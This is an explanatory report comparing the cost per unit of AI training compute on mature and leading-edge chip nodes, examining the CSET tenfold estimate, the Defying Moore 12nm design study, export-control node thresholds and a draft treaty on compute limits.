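# The Cost of AI Compute on Mature and Leading-Edge Chip Processes

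## Process nodes, wafers and the cost of a unit of compute

AI chips are processors specialised for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A few factories make the best AI chips, using the newest chipmaking technology. More countries can make AI chips with older technology, but those chips do less work per dollar and per unit of electricity.

The size of the cost gap between mature and leading-edge processes matters for arms control as well as for industry. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can govern AI more effectively through computing power, or "compute", than through data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis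 and colleagues (2025) turned that idea into a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit. Members would cap the size of training runs, monitor the plants that make AI chips and, by default, refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. Such a state would have to make its own chips, probably on equipment older than the best available, which raises the question of what each unit of training compute would cost it.

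*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the cost gap between mature and leading-edge chips at ten times or more. *Defying Moore*, a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, put the speed gap at just under three times and argued that good design could close it. Because one figure measures cost and the other speed, they can't be compared directly.

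### From wafer to working chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines build many copies of the same circuit across its surface, and a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The largest AI dies measure around 800 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for roughly 65 of these. Some will have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If 39 of the 65 work, the yield is 60 percent. The manufacturer pays for the whole wafer however many dies work, so a fall in yield from 60 to 30 percent doubles the cost of each working die.

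To become an AI chip, a working die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and packaging to join the two. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, counts memory and packaging separately from the logic wafers that supply the processor.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer node with denser transistors. The logic wafers that Epoch AI tracked for leading AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were of the 3nm and 5nm classes. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that engineers design each AI chip for one node, using a design kit that the factory supplies. A state that obtained the plans for a 5nm chip therefore could not simply manufacture it at 12nm.

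A circuit that multiplies two numbers needs a certain number of transistors, which are tiny switches, so more multipliers fit on the same die when the transistors are smaller. Denser logic chips therefore have greater computing power, as the Hoover Institution's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2023) notes. Smaller transistors also use less energy, because a transistor moves a small electric charge each time it switches, and a smaller one with shorter wires has less charge to move. They also switch faster. *Defying Moore* estimates that, compared with the same circuit at 12nm, a 5nm version takes up 22 percent of the area, draws 43 percent of the power and needs 51 percent of the time to respond.

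These gains are getting harder to achieve. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the energy used by the hardware that holds information on a chip has lately been falling more slowly, while the cost of manufacturing each unit of chip area has risen. A newer node fits more computing into each square millimetre, but at a higher manufacturing cost for that area.

### What the nanometres measure

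Node names once tracked a real dimension, roughly the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off, but they no longer do. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a circuit from 16nm to 12nm shrinks its area by 14 percent. If the names were lengths, the area would shrink by 44 percent. Moving from 12nm to 3nm would cut the area to a sixteenth, but the estimate is about a seventh.

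Regulators have had the same trouble with memory chips, for which the nanometre figure is still nominally a measurement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the US agency in charge of export controls, had defined advanced memory by an 18nm "half-pitch", half the distance between repeated features. It dropped that test because manufacturers could fit in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cells or stacking layers. The new test was a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, the value an industry roadmap gave for 18nm. Weeks later the agency lowered the threshold to 0.20, after finding that actual "18nm" memory was less dense than the roadmap implied.

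Transistors per square millimetre is the better measure for processors. The agency itself uses it to estimate how many transistors a die contains, multiplying the die's area by the density that the node allows.

### Where "mature" begins

People in the industry call older nodes "mature" or "legacy", but there is no agreed cutoff for the category. Lim (2024), in *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*, uses the terms interchangeably and describes the chips as those used in household appliances and electric vehicles.

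Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a processor counts as a restricted data-centre chip if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or if it has non-planar transistors at any node, unless the factory can show otherwise, for instance through a trusted designer or a low transistor count. Current runs flat along the silicon in a planar transistor, while in a FinFET, the most common non-planar kind, it runs through a raised fin with the gate on several sides.

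The American rules for chip-factory subsidies set a second, different boundary. They appear in *Legacy semiconductor* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, and class processors of the 28nm generation or older as legacy unless they use FinFETs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses 28nm as its boundary, but it classes chips made at 28nm or better as "advanced". A 28nm processor without FinFETs is therefore legacy under the subsidy rules but would be advanced under the treaty.

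Khan, writing when the best chips were already at 5nm, counted four generations of chips, from 16nm down, as "state-of-the-art". That group includes 12nm, which *Defying Moore* calls a mature node in an article entirely about what designers can do with it. Khan's tenfold gap between state-of-the-art and old chips therefore can't be applied to 12nm without checking which nodes the calculation compared. Below, "mature" means 12nm and older, unless a source draws the line elsewhere.

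### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022 and now a common unit for measuring computing capacity, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a number format called FP16.

FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. The shorter format is less precise but quicker to process. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and common formats have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. A comparison between nodes has to use the same format for both chips or state that the formats differ. Otherwise, a new chip running FP8 appears to have about twice the advantage over an old chip running FP16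 that its transistors alone provide. Scher and colleagues address this problem in their draft treaty by counting operations either as their FP16 equivalent or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the official size of a training run by switching to FP8.

No chip runs at its peak speed for long, because processors sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues use 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s running FP8 have a combined peak of about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At half that speed, they take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the draft treaty's monitoring starts. With FP16, the same job would take two weeks.

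### The formula

All of this goes into one fraction, with everything the owner pays on top and all the work the chip does underneath:

cost per FLOP = (chip + share of server and building + lifetime electricity) / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in service)

The cost penalty of an older node is its cost per FLOP divided by the cost per FLOP on a leading-edge node. In an example with invented round numbers, the older chip has a fifth of the newer one's speed and sells for a third of its price, but both take up the same space and draw the same power. Each is used for 100 million seconds, a little over three years.

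| | Newer chip | Older chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of server and building | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Lifetime electricity | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Lifetime work (FLOP) | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | $1.25 | $3.75 |

A unit of compute costs 3 times as much on the older chip as on the newer one. Counting only the price of the chips, it would cost about 1.7 times as much, because the older chip is cheap. But the older chip uses as much floor space and electricity as the newer one while doing a fifth of the work, which raises the ratio to 3.

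Small changes in the assumptions can change the penalty considerably. If better design raised the older chip's utilisation to 60 percent, the penalty would drop to 2. If the newer chip could run FP8 and the older one could not, the penalty would double to 6. The penalty also depends on how long the older chip stays in service, and a state with no access to newer chips has good reason to keep its old ones running. If the older chip lasted twice as long, its electricity bill would double, but its other costs would be spread over twice the work and the penalty would fall to 1.75.

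Real chips show the same gap between purchase price and cost of computation. Nvidia's top AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet Epoch AI calculates that the later one, the H100, performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Only part of that gain comes from the denser transistors of newer nodes, because designers also improved the chips' architecture and moved to lower-precision formats over the same years.

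### Price, production cost and equal terms

The "chip" term in the formula can mean either the manufacturer's cost or the price a buyer pays, which includes profit, often for several companies. CSET estimated that a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, charged about $17,000 for a 5nm wafer in 2020, or $238 for each chip in CSET's model. The H100 is a different and later product, but its $34,000 price gives an idea of how much memory, packaging, design work and profit margins can add to the foundry's charge.

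Production cost is harder to find. In the CSET estimate, about $4,200 of the wafer price covers the year's depreciation of plant and equipment, and the remaining $12,800 combines other costs and markup. The consultancy behind Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* has a model of manufacturing costs by node, but only subscribers can see it. The wafer figures in *Defying Moore* are also prices, so they include the foundry's profit. If a foundry took a higher margin on its newest node, that node would look more expensive to manufacture than it is.

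For a state with its own factories, what matters is production cost, which is not necessarily lower than the market price. Foundries can sell old-node wafers cheaply partly because their equipment has already lost most of its value. CSET estimated the investment in 16/12nm capacity at $11,220 for each wafer processed per year, but counted only $993 of that toward the cost of a wafer made in 2020, five years after mass production began. For a new 16/12nm plant, the depreciation rate CSET used for 5nm would give about $2,800 per wafer.

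Analysts also differ over what to hold constant. *Defying Moore* holds die area constant and compares how fast a die of about 800 square millimetres would run at each node. The CSET estimate holds the amount of circuitry constant instead. Its wafer and chip prices imply that a 16/12nm wafer produces about 12 chips and a 5nm wafer about 71, so the same chip takes up about six times as much silicon at the older node.

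A treaty's members would want to compare chips at equal computing power, because they worry about the model a training run produces. A comparison at equal chip area can be converted into one at equal computing power. If the older chip cost as much as the newer one to buy, house and power, a speed gap of 2.9 times would make the same computing power cost 2.9 times as much on the older chip. Cheaper wafers would lower that ratio, and a higher electricity bill per chip would raise it.

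## The view that older chips cost at least ten times more

Khan's tenfold figure comes from a cost model in *AI Chips*, a longer technical report that Khan and Alexander Mann published through CSET in April 2020. They attributed the higher cost to electricity, because older AI chips have larger transistors that use more power. They concluded that the energy bill soon becomes unaffordable, so anyone relying on older chips faces costs and delays at least ten times greater than with the best ones.

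In the manufacturing half of their model, a foundry would charge only about 1.4 times as much to make the same circuitry at 16/12nm as at 5nm. A tenfold cost difference therefore has to come from electricity, from nodes much older than 16nm, or from both.

### One chip rebuilt at each node

Khan and Mann started from the P100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2016. According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), a Chinese technology site's account of the model, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a 16nm die of 610 square millimetres, or about 25 million per square millimetre. Khan and Mann imagined a 5nm chip of the same size, which would hold 90.7 billion transistors at the newer node's density, nearly six times as many. They then calculated what this chip would cost at older nodes, changing only the density in its specification.

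At the P100's density, a chip with the same 90.7 billion transistors would need about 3,600 square millimetres of silicon. The largest AI dies measure around 800 square millimetres, so a manufacturer would have to split the design across at least five dies, and passing data between them takes extra time and energy.

A 5nm wafer provides 71.4 of these chips in the model. The wafer's area would fit 116, so the calculation excludes more than a third of it, presumably to account for incomplete dies at the edge and defects. The model's prices imply 12 chips per wafer at 16/12nm, which uses the same share of the silicon. That share is reasonable for a chip split into five dies, but it would be far too high for a single die of 3,600 square millimetres, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

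### From factory investment to chip price

The foundry in the model is TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so Khan and Mann inferred them from its investments and accounts. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) goes back through their calculation.

Khan and Mann first divided the initial investment in each of 23 TSMC factory sites by the number of wafers the site could process in a year. They then fitted an exponential curve to the results, which rose over time. For each node, they used the curve's value at the date the node entered production as its capital investment per wafer of yearly capacity. This was $11,220 at 16/12nm and about $16,700 at 5nm.

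They then worked out how much of that investment to charge to a wafer made in 2020. They subtracted what TSMC would already have written off and took 25.29 percent of the remainder. A 5nm plant was new, so they charged $4,235 to each of its wafers. The 16/12nm plants had been running since 2015 and by this method had lost about two-thirds of their value, so they charged $993 per wafer.

Depreciation came to 24.93 percent of TSMC's revenue between 2004 and 2018. Khan and Mann estimated wafer prices by assuming that this share held for every node. For a 5nm wafer, dividing depreciation of $4,235 by 0.2493 gives a price of $16,988. The other three-quarters of the price covers materials, labour, research and profit.

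Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives the wafer and chip prices for three nodes. Those prices determine the number of chips per wafer, and the 24.93 percent ratio gives the split of the 7nm wafer.

| | 16/12nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital consumed per wafer | $993 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and markup | $2,991 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Wafer price | $3,984 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
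| Chips per wafer | 12 | 40 | 71 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $233 | $238 |
| Price relative to 5nm | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1 |

The 5nm wafer costs 4.3 times as much as the 16/12nm wafer but holds 5.9 times as many chips, so each chip is cheaper. A chip costs almost the same at 5nm as at 7nm, partly because 5nm requires expensive equipment. Tom's Hardware cites the scanners that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which cost about $120 million each. For every 45,000 wafers it starts in a month, a plant needs one scanner per layer printed this way. A 5nm chip can have 14 such layers, so the scanners alone can cost almost $1.7 billion.

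Khan and Mann also added the cost of designing and packaging the chip. For the 5nm version, Leiphone gives $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, which brings the total to $426. The design cost per chip is this low only if many chips are sold. Leiphone also quotes an estimate from the research firm International Business Strategies that designing a 5nm chip costs $476 million, which would have to be spread over about 4.4 million chips to come to $108 each.

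If design and packaging cost the same at 16/12nm as at 5nm, the older chip would cost $519, 1.2 times as much as the 5nm one. In practice, design is cheaper at older nodes, but packaging five dies probably costs more than packaging one.

### What could raise the manufacturing penalty

A gap of 1.4 understates the disadvantage of older chips in at least two ways. First, their transistors switch more slowly, so a chip with the same number of transistors does less work in the same time. Tom's Hardware puts the speed gain from 7nm to 5nm at 15 percent for the same power. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 12nm circuit runs at about half the speed of a 5nm one, which would make the manufacturing cost per operation 2.7 times as high.

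The cost also depends on the age of the factory. The $3,984 wafer comes from a plant that TSMC had mostly paid off, but a state that lost access to foreign chips might have to build a new one, where the capital cost per wafer would be about $2,840 instead of $993. If other costs stayed the same, the chip would cost $484, twice as much as at 5nm. If they rose in proportion to capital costs, as they do in the model, it would cost about $945, four times as much as at 5nm. The actual cost would probably be closer to the lower figure, because a wafer needs no more chemicals or labour in a new plant than in an old one.

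Jones, whose company sells a competing cost model, judged the 90nm wafer prices too low and the 5nm prices too high, an error that would also make older nodes look cheaper than they are. The manufacturing penalty at 16/12nm is a factor of 7.8 under the most pessimistic assumptions, which are a new plant, costs that rise in proportion and transistors at half speed, and nothing in the model's manufacturing figures raises it to ten.

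### Where a factor of ten comes from

Over a chip's lifetime, the penalty is an average of two others: one for producing the chip and one for powering it. The weights are the shares of the newer chip's cost that go to each. For chips that do the same total amount of work,

lifetime penalty = (1 − s) × production penalty + s × electricity penalty

where s is electricity's share of the 5nm chip's lifetime cost. An average can't be larger than the larger of its parts. If producing the older chip costs 1.4 times as much, the total reaches ten only if powering it costs more than ten times as much. With electricity at half of the 5nm chip's lifetime cost, the electricity penalty would have to be 18.6.

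The gap is much smaller at 12nm. According to *Defying Moore*, a 12nm circuit draws 2.3 times as much power as the same circuit at 5nm. If it also takes about twice as long over each operation, it uses 4.6 times the energy for the same work. Assuming again that electricity is half the lifetime cost of the newer chip, the older chip costs 1.9 times as much over its lifetime if the two run at the same speed, and 3.6 times as much if it runs at half speed. Even with the pessimistic manufacturing figure of 7.8, the lifetime cost ratio rises only to about 6.

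Khan counted 16nm and 12nm chips as state-of-the-art, so the "old technology" in the tenfold claim means chips made at 20nm and larger nodes. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, lists the nodes in the model's price table as 90, 65, 40, 28, 20, 16/12, 10, 7 and 5nm. Five of the nine are old by Khan's definition.

Both halves of the cost grow quickly toward 90nm. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) puts the cost of manufacturing a wafer at $411 for 90nm and $4,235 for 5nm. The 5nm figure is the model's capital charge, so the 90nm figure probably is too. Applying the same ratio as before gives a 90nm wafer price of about $1,650. That is less than half the price at 16/12nm, but the wafer holds far less circuitry.

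The manufacturing cost at 90nm depends on the transistor density. If density halved at each of the four steps from 20nm back to 90nm, and 20nm was as dense as 16/12nm, the imaginary chip would need about 58,000 square millimetres of silicon, or more than seventy of the largest dies. A wafer would provide enough for only three-quarters of a chip, and the chip would cost around $2,200, about nine times the price at 5nm. This rough reconstruction suggests that manufacturing alone would make the chip nearly ten times more expensive at 90nm than at 5nm.

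Electricity raises the total further. CSET treats a thousandfold gain in efficiency as equal to 26 years of improvement in general-purpose processors, or a doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, a tenfold gap in energy use takes almost nine years to develop. Nine years before 2020 was 2011, when Intel introduced its 22nm chips. The gap in manufacturing cost at such nodes would be less than tenfold, so the gap in lifetime cost would also be somewhat less than tenfold. By this estimate, "at least ten times" is about right for chips at around 40nm and above, a little high for 28nm, and much too high for 16nm.

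The trend line is a rough guide because it includes improvements in processor design as well as in transistors. If anything, it overstates how much of the energy gap comes from the process node.

### The figure of 33 times

Buteau gives a larger multiple in *Compute is not a commodity*, reporting that AI chips from leading nodes are about 33 times as cost-effective as those from "trailing" nodes when both production and operating costs are included. The figure is taken from a 2026 journal article by Wenqiang Lu, which compares chips across nodes by production, design, packaging and yearly energy cost. Khan and Mann used the same components, so their report is probably the original source.

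Buteau does not say which nodes the figure compares, but we can estimate their age. The manufacturing penalty is about nine at the oldest node, so the electricity penalty would have to be well above 33 for the average to reach 33. At one doubling every 2.6 years, a gap of 33 takes 13 years to develop, which suggests technology from about 2007 or earlier, at the 90nm or 65nm end of the table. On the model's assumptions, a state with 12nm or even 28nm equipment would not face a penalty this large. Buteau also warns against treating the number as a constant, since it depends on the reference chip, electricity price, utilisation and building overhead.

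The largest multiples in the two CSET publications combine the effects of newer technology and specialised design. Khan and Mann wrote that running an AI application on "older AI chips or general-purpose chips" can cost tens to thousands of times more. In the shorter brief, Khan attributes a factor of at least 10 to the newer technology and another 10 to 1,000 to designing a chip specifically for training AI. Multiplying them gives 100 to 10,000. But specialised design doesn't require a new node. Engineers can lay out a chip with many low-precision multipliers at 28nm as well as at 5nm, so a state making its own AI chips would face only the cost increase from using older technology.

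### Why frontier AI seemed to need current chips

Khan and Mann were writing about how to control the spread of AI technology, and they asked whether a country cut off from the best chips could use worse ones instead. Their answer depended on how much AI developers were already spending on computing. Training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million even on the best hardware. Khan notes that computing made up nearly 30 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2017. If computing had cost ten times as much, the company's total costs would have been about 3.7 times as high.

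Instead of spending more, a developer can train for longer. With the same number of chips, each a tenth as fast, a month of training becomes ten months. Such a delay was especially damaging because, as Khan points out, the computation used for the largest training runs had been doubling every few months since 2012. If the doubling time were four months, a developer limited to a tenth of the computation would be about 13 months behind, and would stay behind for as long as that limit lasted.

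CSET makes the same argument about inference, the use of a model after training, which could take many times longer and cost many times more on older or less specialised chips. A company with a slow and expensive service would struggle to earn back what it had spent on training.

Khan and Mann thought this cost difference mattered for policy because only a handful of factories, with 8.5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity by Khan's count, could make state-of-the-art chips. The United States and its allies controlled almost all of these factories, along with the equipment they needed. A Chinese firm had recently acquired a small amount of comparable capacity, but Khan believed that a joint effort to restrict the technology could keep China from producing such chips for a decade or longer.

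The policy and the cost estimate use the same boundary, at 16nm. The tenfold penalty is an argument for keeping a rival on 20nm equipment or older, but it is much weaker evidence about the difference between 12nm and 5nm, since both are on the advanced side of that boundary. For a state outside a treaty, the penalty therefore depends heavily on the age of its best equipment. If it can run a 12nm process, the model's figures imply a penalty in the low single digits, or about sixfold under the harshest assumptions. If it has to fall back on 40nm, a tenfold penalty is plausible.

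The argument also assumes that the developer has to limit its spending. A company that pays ten times as much as its competitors for computing will probably lose to them, but a government that wants one powerful model for military reasons may not care about the cost.

### A model of 2020

The calculation is now more than six years old. TSMC had just started making 5nm chips when the report came out, and Tom's Hardware cautions that the company never confirmed any of the prices. TSMC and its competitors have since moved to 3nm, so the 5nm chip that was the best case in 2020 is no longer the best available.

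The costs the model omits have also become more important. Its $426 chip includes no high-bandwidth memory and no share of a server or a building. At the 2020 price of a 16/12nm wafer, a P100 die would have cost about $56 from the foundry, while Nvidia's price for the finished chip in 2016 was $5,700. Electricity is a large expense relative to a production cost of a few hundred dollars, and Buteau relays from Lu's article that the energy bill can exceed the cost of producing the chip. The same bill would be small compared with the $34,000 price of an H100, so a large gap in energy use would add little to the lifetime penalty.

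The P100 was a sensible reference chip in 2020, but designers have learned a lot since. Khan and Mann kept the specification fixed at every node to isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, but an engineer who has to work at an old node can change the design.

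## The view that better chip design can make up for an old node

In *Defying Moore* (2025), the computer architects Michael Davies and Karthikeyan Sankaralingam first changed only the node, as Khan and Mann had done. They estimated that moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm would make it at most just under three times as fast at typical AI work. They then kept the node at 12nm, changed the design, and concluded that a well-designed 12nm chip can slightly outperform Nvidia's 5nm H100.

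### Why a newer node speeds up only part of the work

The operations involved in training a model have different bottlenecks. Multiplying large matrices is compute-bound because it keeps the arithmetic units busy. Adding two long lists of numbers is bandwidth-bound because it takes little arithmetic but a lot of data, so the processor mostly waits for memory. Small or irregular operations are latency-bound, which means they do too little at a time to keep either the arithmetic units or the memory busy.

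The overall speed-up depends on how much of the running time each kind of work takes and how much faster it becomes:

speed-up = 1 / (compute share / compute gain + bandwidth share / bandwidth gain + latency share / latency gain)

Davies and Sankaralingam estimated how much three kinds of work would speed up between 12nm and 3nm on a die of about 800 square millimetres. Compute-bound work runs 14.5 times as fast, because the die holds 6.7 times as many arithmetic units and each runs 2.165 times as fast. Bandwidth-bound work doesn't speed up, because the memory's speed doesn't depend on the processor's node. Latency-bound work speeds up somewhat because the caches are larger. They modelled this gain as a power of the 6.7-fold increase in area, with exponents from 0.25 to 1. An exponent of 0.5 gives a speedup of about 2.6 times.

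For large language models, they used shares of 64 percent compute, 26 percent bandwidth and 10 percent latency:

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Suppose a job takes an hour on the 12nm chip. The 38 minutes of compute-bound work shrink to less than 3, and the 6 minutes of latency-bound work to just over 2. The 16 minutes of waiting for memory don't change, so the job still takes about 21 minutes. For MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, the estimated compute share is half, and the gain drops to a factor of 2.1.

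### The cost in silicon

The table gives the article's estimates for each node relative to 12nm, along with its modelled speeds for large language models. The last row divides speed by wafer price.

| | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
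| Power of the same circuit | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Modelled speed of a full-size die | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Speed per dollar of silicon | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A 3nm die is 2.9 times as fast as a 12nm die, but the wafer costs 2.62 times as much. If the yield is the same at both nodes, the silicon for a given amount of training costs only about 1.1 times as much at 12nm. This comparison covers only the silicon, though. A developer using 12nm chips would need 2.9 times as many, and each would need its own memory and place in a server.

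These inputs are less exact than their decimal places suggest. The scaling equations the article cites stop at 7nm, and its cost figures come from a 2019 news story, published years before anyone sold 3nm wafers. The density figures hold up reasonably well. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) puts the density gain at 1.7 times from 7nm to 5nm and less than 1.5 times from 5nm to 3nm, compared with the 1.8 and 1.6 implied by the table. Using the later numbers leaves the speed-up at about 2.9.

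### Checks against real chips

Davies and Sankaralingam tested their formula on Nvidia's V100, a 12nm chip, and its 7nm successor, the A100. They measured how the V100 divided its time, entered the known differences in peak speed and memory bandwidth, and compared the predictions with actual running times. For BERT, an early language model, the formula predicted a speed-up of 2.3 and the actual speed-up was 2.1. The formula was least accurate for a recommendation system that spent most of its time on latency-bound work, where it predicted 1.8 and the actual speed-up was 1.2. None of the six predictions was too low, so the formula may slightly overestimate the benefit of a newer chip.

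The test supports the way the formula combines the three kinds of work, but not the inputs for 3nm. The A100 inputs were known specifications, including memory about 1.7 times as fast as the V100's, whereas the 3nm inputs include a projected figure of 14.5 and an assumption that memory stays the same.

Google made its TPU v3 AI chip at 16nm and its successor, the TPU v4, at 7nm. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that the newer chip is 2.1 times as fast. With the table's values for those nodes, the formula gives 2.2. Google also improved the memory and the design, so the node alone probably accounts for only part of the speedup.

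### Two 12nm designs

Nvidia's progress suggests that a designer could recover a lot of speed without a new node. The A100 trained BERT 2.1 times as fast as the V100, and by Nvidia's figures the H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the A100. The gain from the 12nm V100 to the 5nm H100 was about fourteenfold, but in the model the node accounts for only a factor of 2.6. The rest came from design, number formats, software and faster memory.

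Nvidia's AI chips, which are graphics processors (GPUs), leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Davies, Labiosa and Sankaralingam (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Conventional Hardware Architectures for Deep-Learning*, found that an A100 training BERT ran at 27 percent of its peak speed. Their own design reached 89 percent in simulation.

*Defying Moore* develops that design into Galileo, a grid of small cores that each process many numbers at once. A controller beside each core sends data to the other cores that will need it without waiting for a request, and one message can supply several cores. Another unit rearranges matrices on their way into the arithmetic circuits. Galileo also omits the GPU's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need.

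Davies and Sankaralingam simulated two versions at 12nm, the G7 to compete with the 7nm A100 and the G5 to compete with the 5nm H100.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
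| Energy per operation (picojoules) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The G7 has about the same peak speed as the A100 but trains the MLPerf models 2.2 times as fast on average, because it keeps more of its arithmetic units busy. Its die is also 41 percent smaller. At the article's wafer prices and with equal yields, the G7's silicon would cost about a sixth as much as the A100's for the same training work, even though it is made on an older node.

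The G5 does less well, because to match the H100's peak speed it would need a die larger than 830 square millimetres, the most that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. Within that limit it reaches 78 percent of the H100's listed peak, which is itself lower than the 989 trillion FLOP/s usually given for the H100.

The G5 still trains 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average, but it is slower on BERT. The BERT result matters more than the average for frontier AI because large language models have a similar structure to BERT. Davies and Sankaralingam attribute the slower result to the H100's automatic use of FP8 and point out that a 12nm chip could use FP8 too.

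They also report that in training the G7 does 6 times as much work per unit of energy as the A100, and the G5 does 3 times as much as the H100. If every chip drew its rated power, the G7 would be only 2.75 times as efficient as the A100, and the G5 only 1.1 times as efficient as the H100. For the G5 to be 3 times as efficient as an H100 drawing 350 watts, it would have to run on about 130 watts, far below its rating of 350.

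### How far the 2.9 depends on its assumptions

The article describes its comparison as being at equal frequency, meaning that the circuits at both nodes run at the same number of cycles per second. But the 14.5 includes a factor of 2.165 for higher frequency, so the calculation doesn't hold frequency equal. Davies and Sankaralingam describe the increase as being at equal power, but that doesn't fit their table either, because 6.7 times as many circuits, each drawing 43 percent of the power, would together draw 2.9 times as much.

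If the frequencies were truly equal, compute-bound work would run 6.7 times as fast and the overall speed-up would be 2.5. Equal frequency is probably closer to what chip companies do, since the article lists both the A100 and the H100 at 1.4 GHz. The inconsistency in frequency makes the old node look worse, so correcting it would strengthen the article's case.

The 64 percent compute share is a more serious problem. The formula should use the share of time that the older chip spends on compute, but according to the article, the BERT figure comes from a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as the H100. A 12nm chip with the same memory would take 14.5 times as long on the compute-bound part, which would then take up about 95 percent of its running time. The whole job would take 9.8 times as long as on the 3nm chip, or 4.8 times as long if both chips ran at the same frequency.

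On the V100, a real 12nm chip, BERT spent 72 percent of its time on compute-bound work, 25 percent on bandwidth-bound work and 3 percent on latency-bound work. Those shares give a speed-up of 3.2, far below 9.8, because the V100's memory is slow by current standards and a much faster processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

Fixed bandwidth therefore limits the benefit of a new node. If 26 percent of the time is spent on memory, even an infinitely fast processor would make the work less than four times as fast. In practice, designers improve the memory too, though more slowly than the processor. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

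Davies and Sankaralingam's partial answer is that a 12nm chip can also use fast memory. That is a good reason to give both chips the same memory, but the node matters more as memory gets faster. If both chips had four times the bandwidth, which would take about seven years at the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the speed gap would grow from 2.9 to 5.4.

The table puts each set of assumptions through the formula and divides the result by the wafer-price ratio of 2.62.

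| Assumptions | Speed gap, 12nm to 3nm | Silicon cost at 12nm relative to 3nm |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Equal frequency | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| BERT's shares on the V100 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Four times the bandwidth on both chips | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 64 percent share applies to the 3nm chip, equal frequency | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 percent share applies to the 3nm chip, higher frequency | 9.8 | 3.7 |

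A speed gap of about a factor of 2.5 to 5 looks most plausible, since the 9.8 figure relies on a frequency increase that would use a lot of power. The silicon cost penalty stays below a factor of 4 in every case because 12nm wafers are much cheaper. But the number of chips, and the memory and servers they need, would rise with the full speed gap.

### Simulated chips and real ones

Nobody has built the G7 or the G5. In their 2021 paper, Davies and colleagues acknowledged they were comparing a simulation with production chips, but said their assumptions about speed, power and area were mostly conservative. They also thought they had probably fitted the design too closely to the MLPerf programs, which would have let them make its caches smaller than other workloads need.

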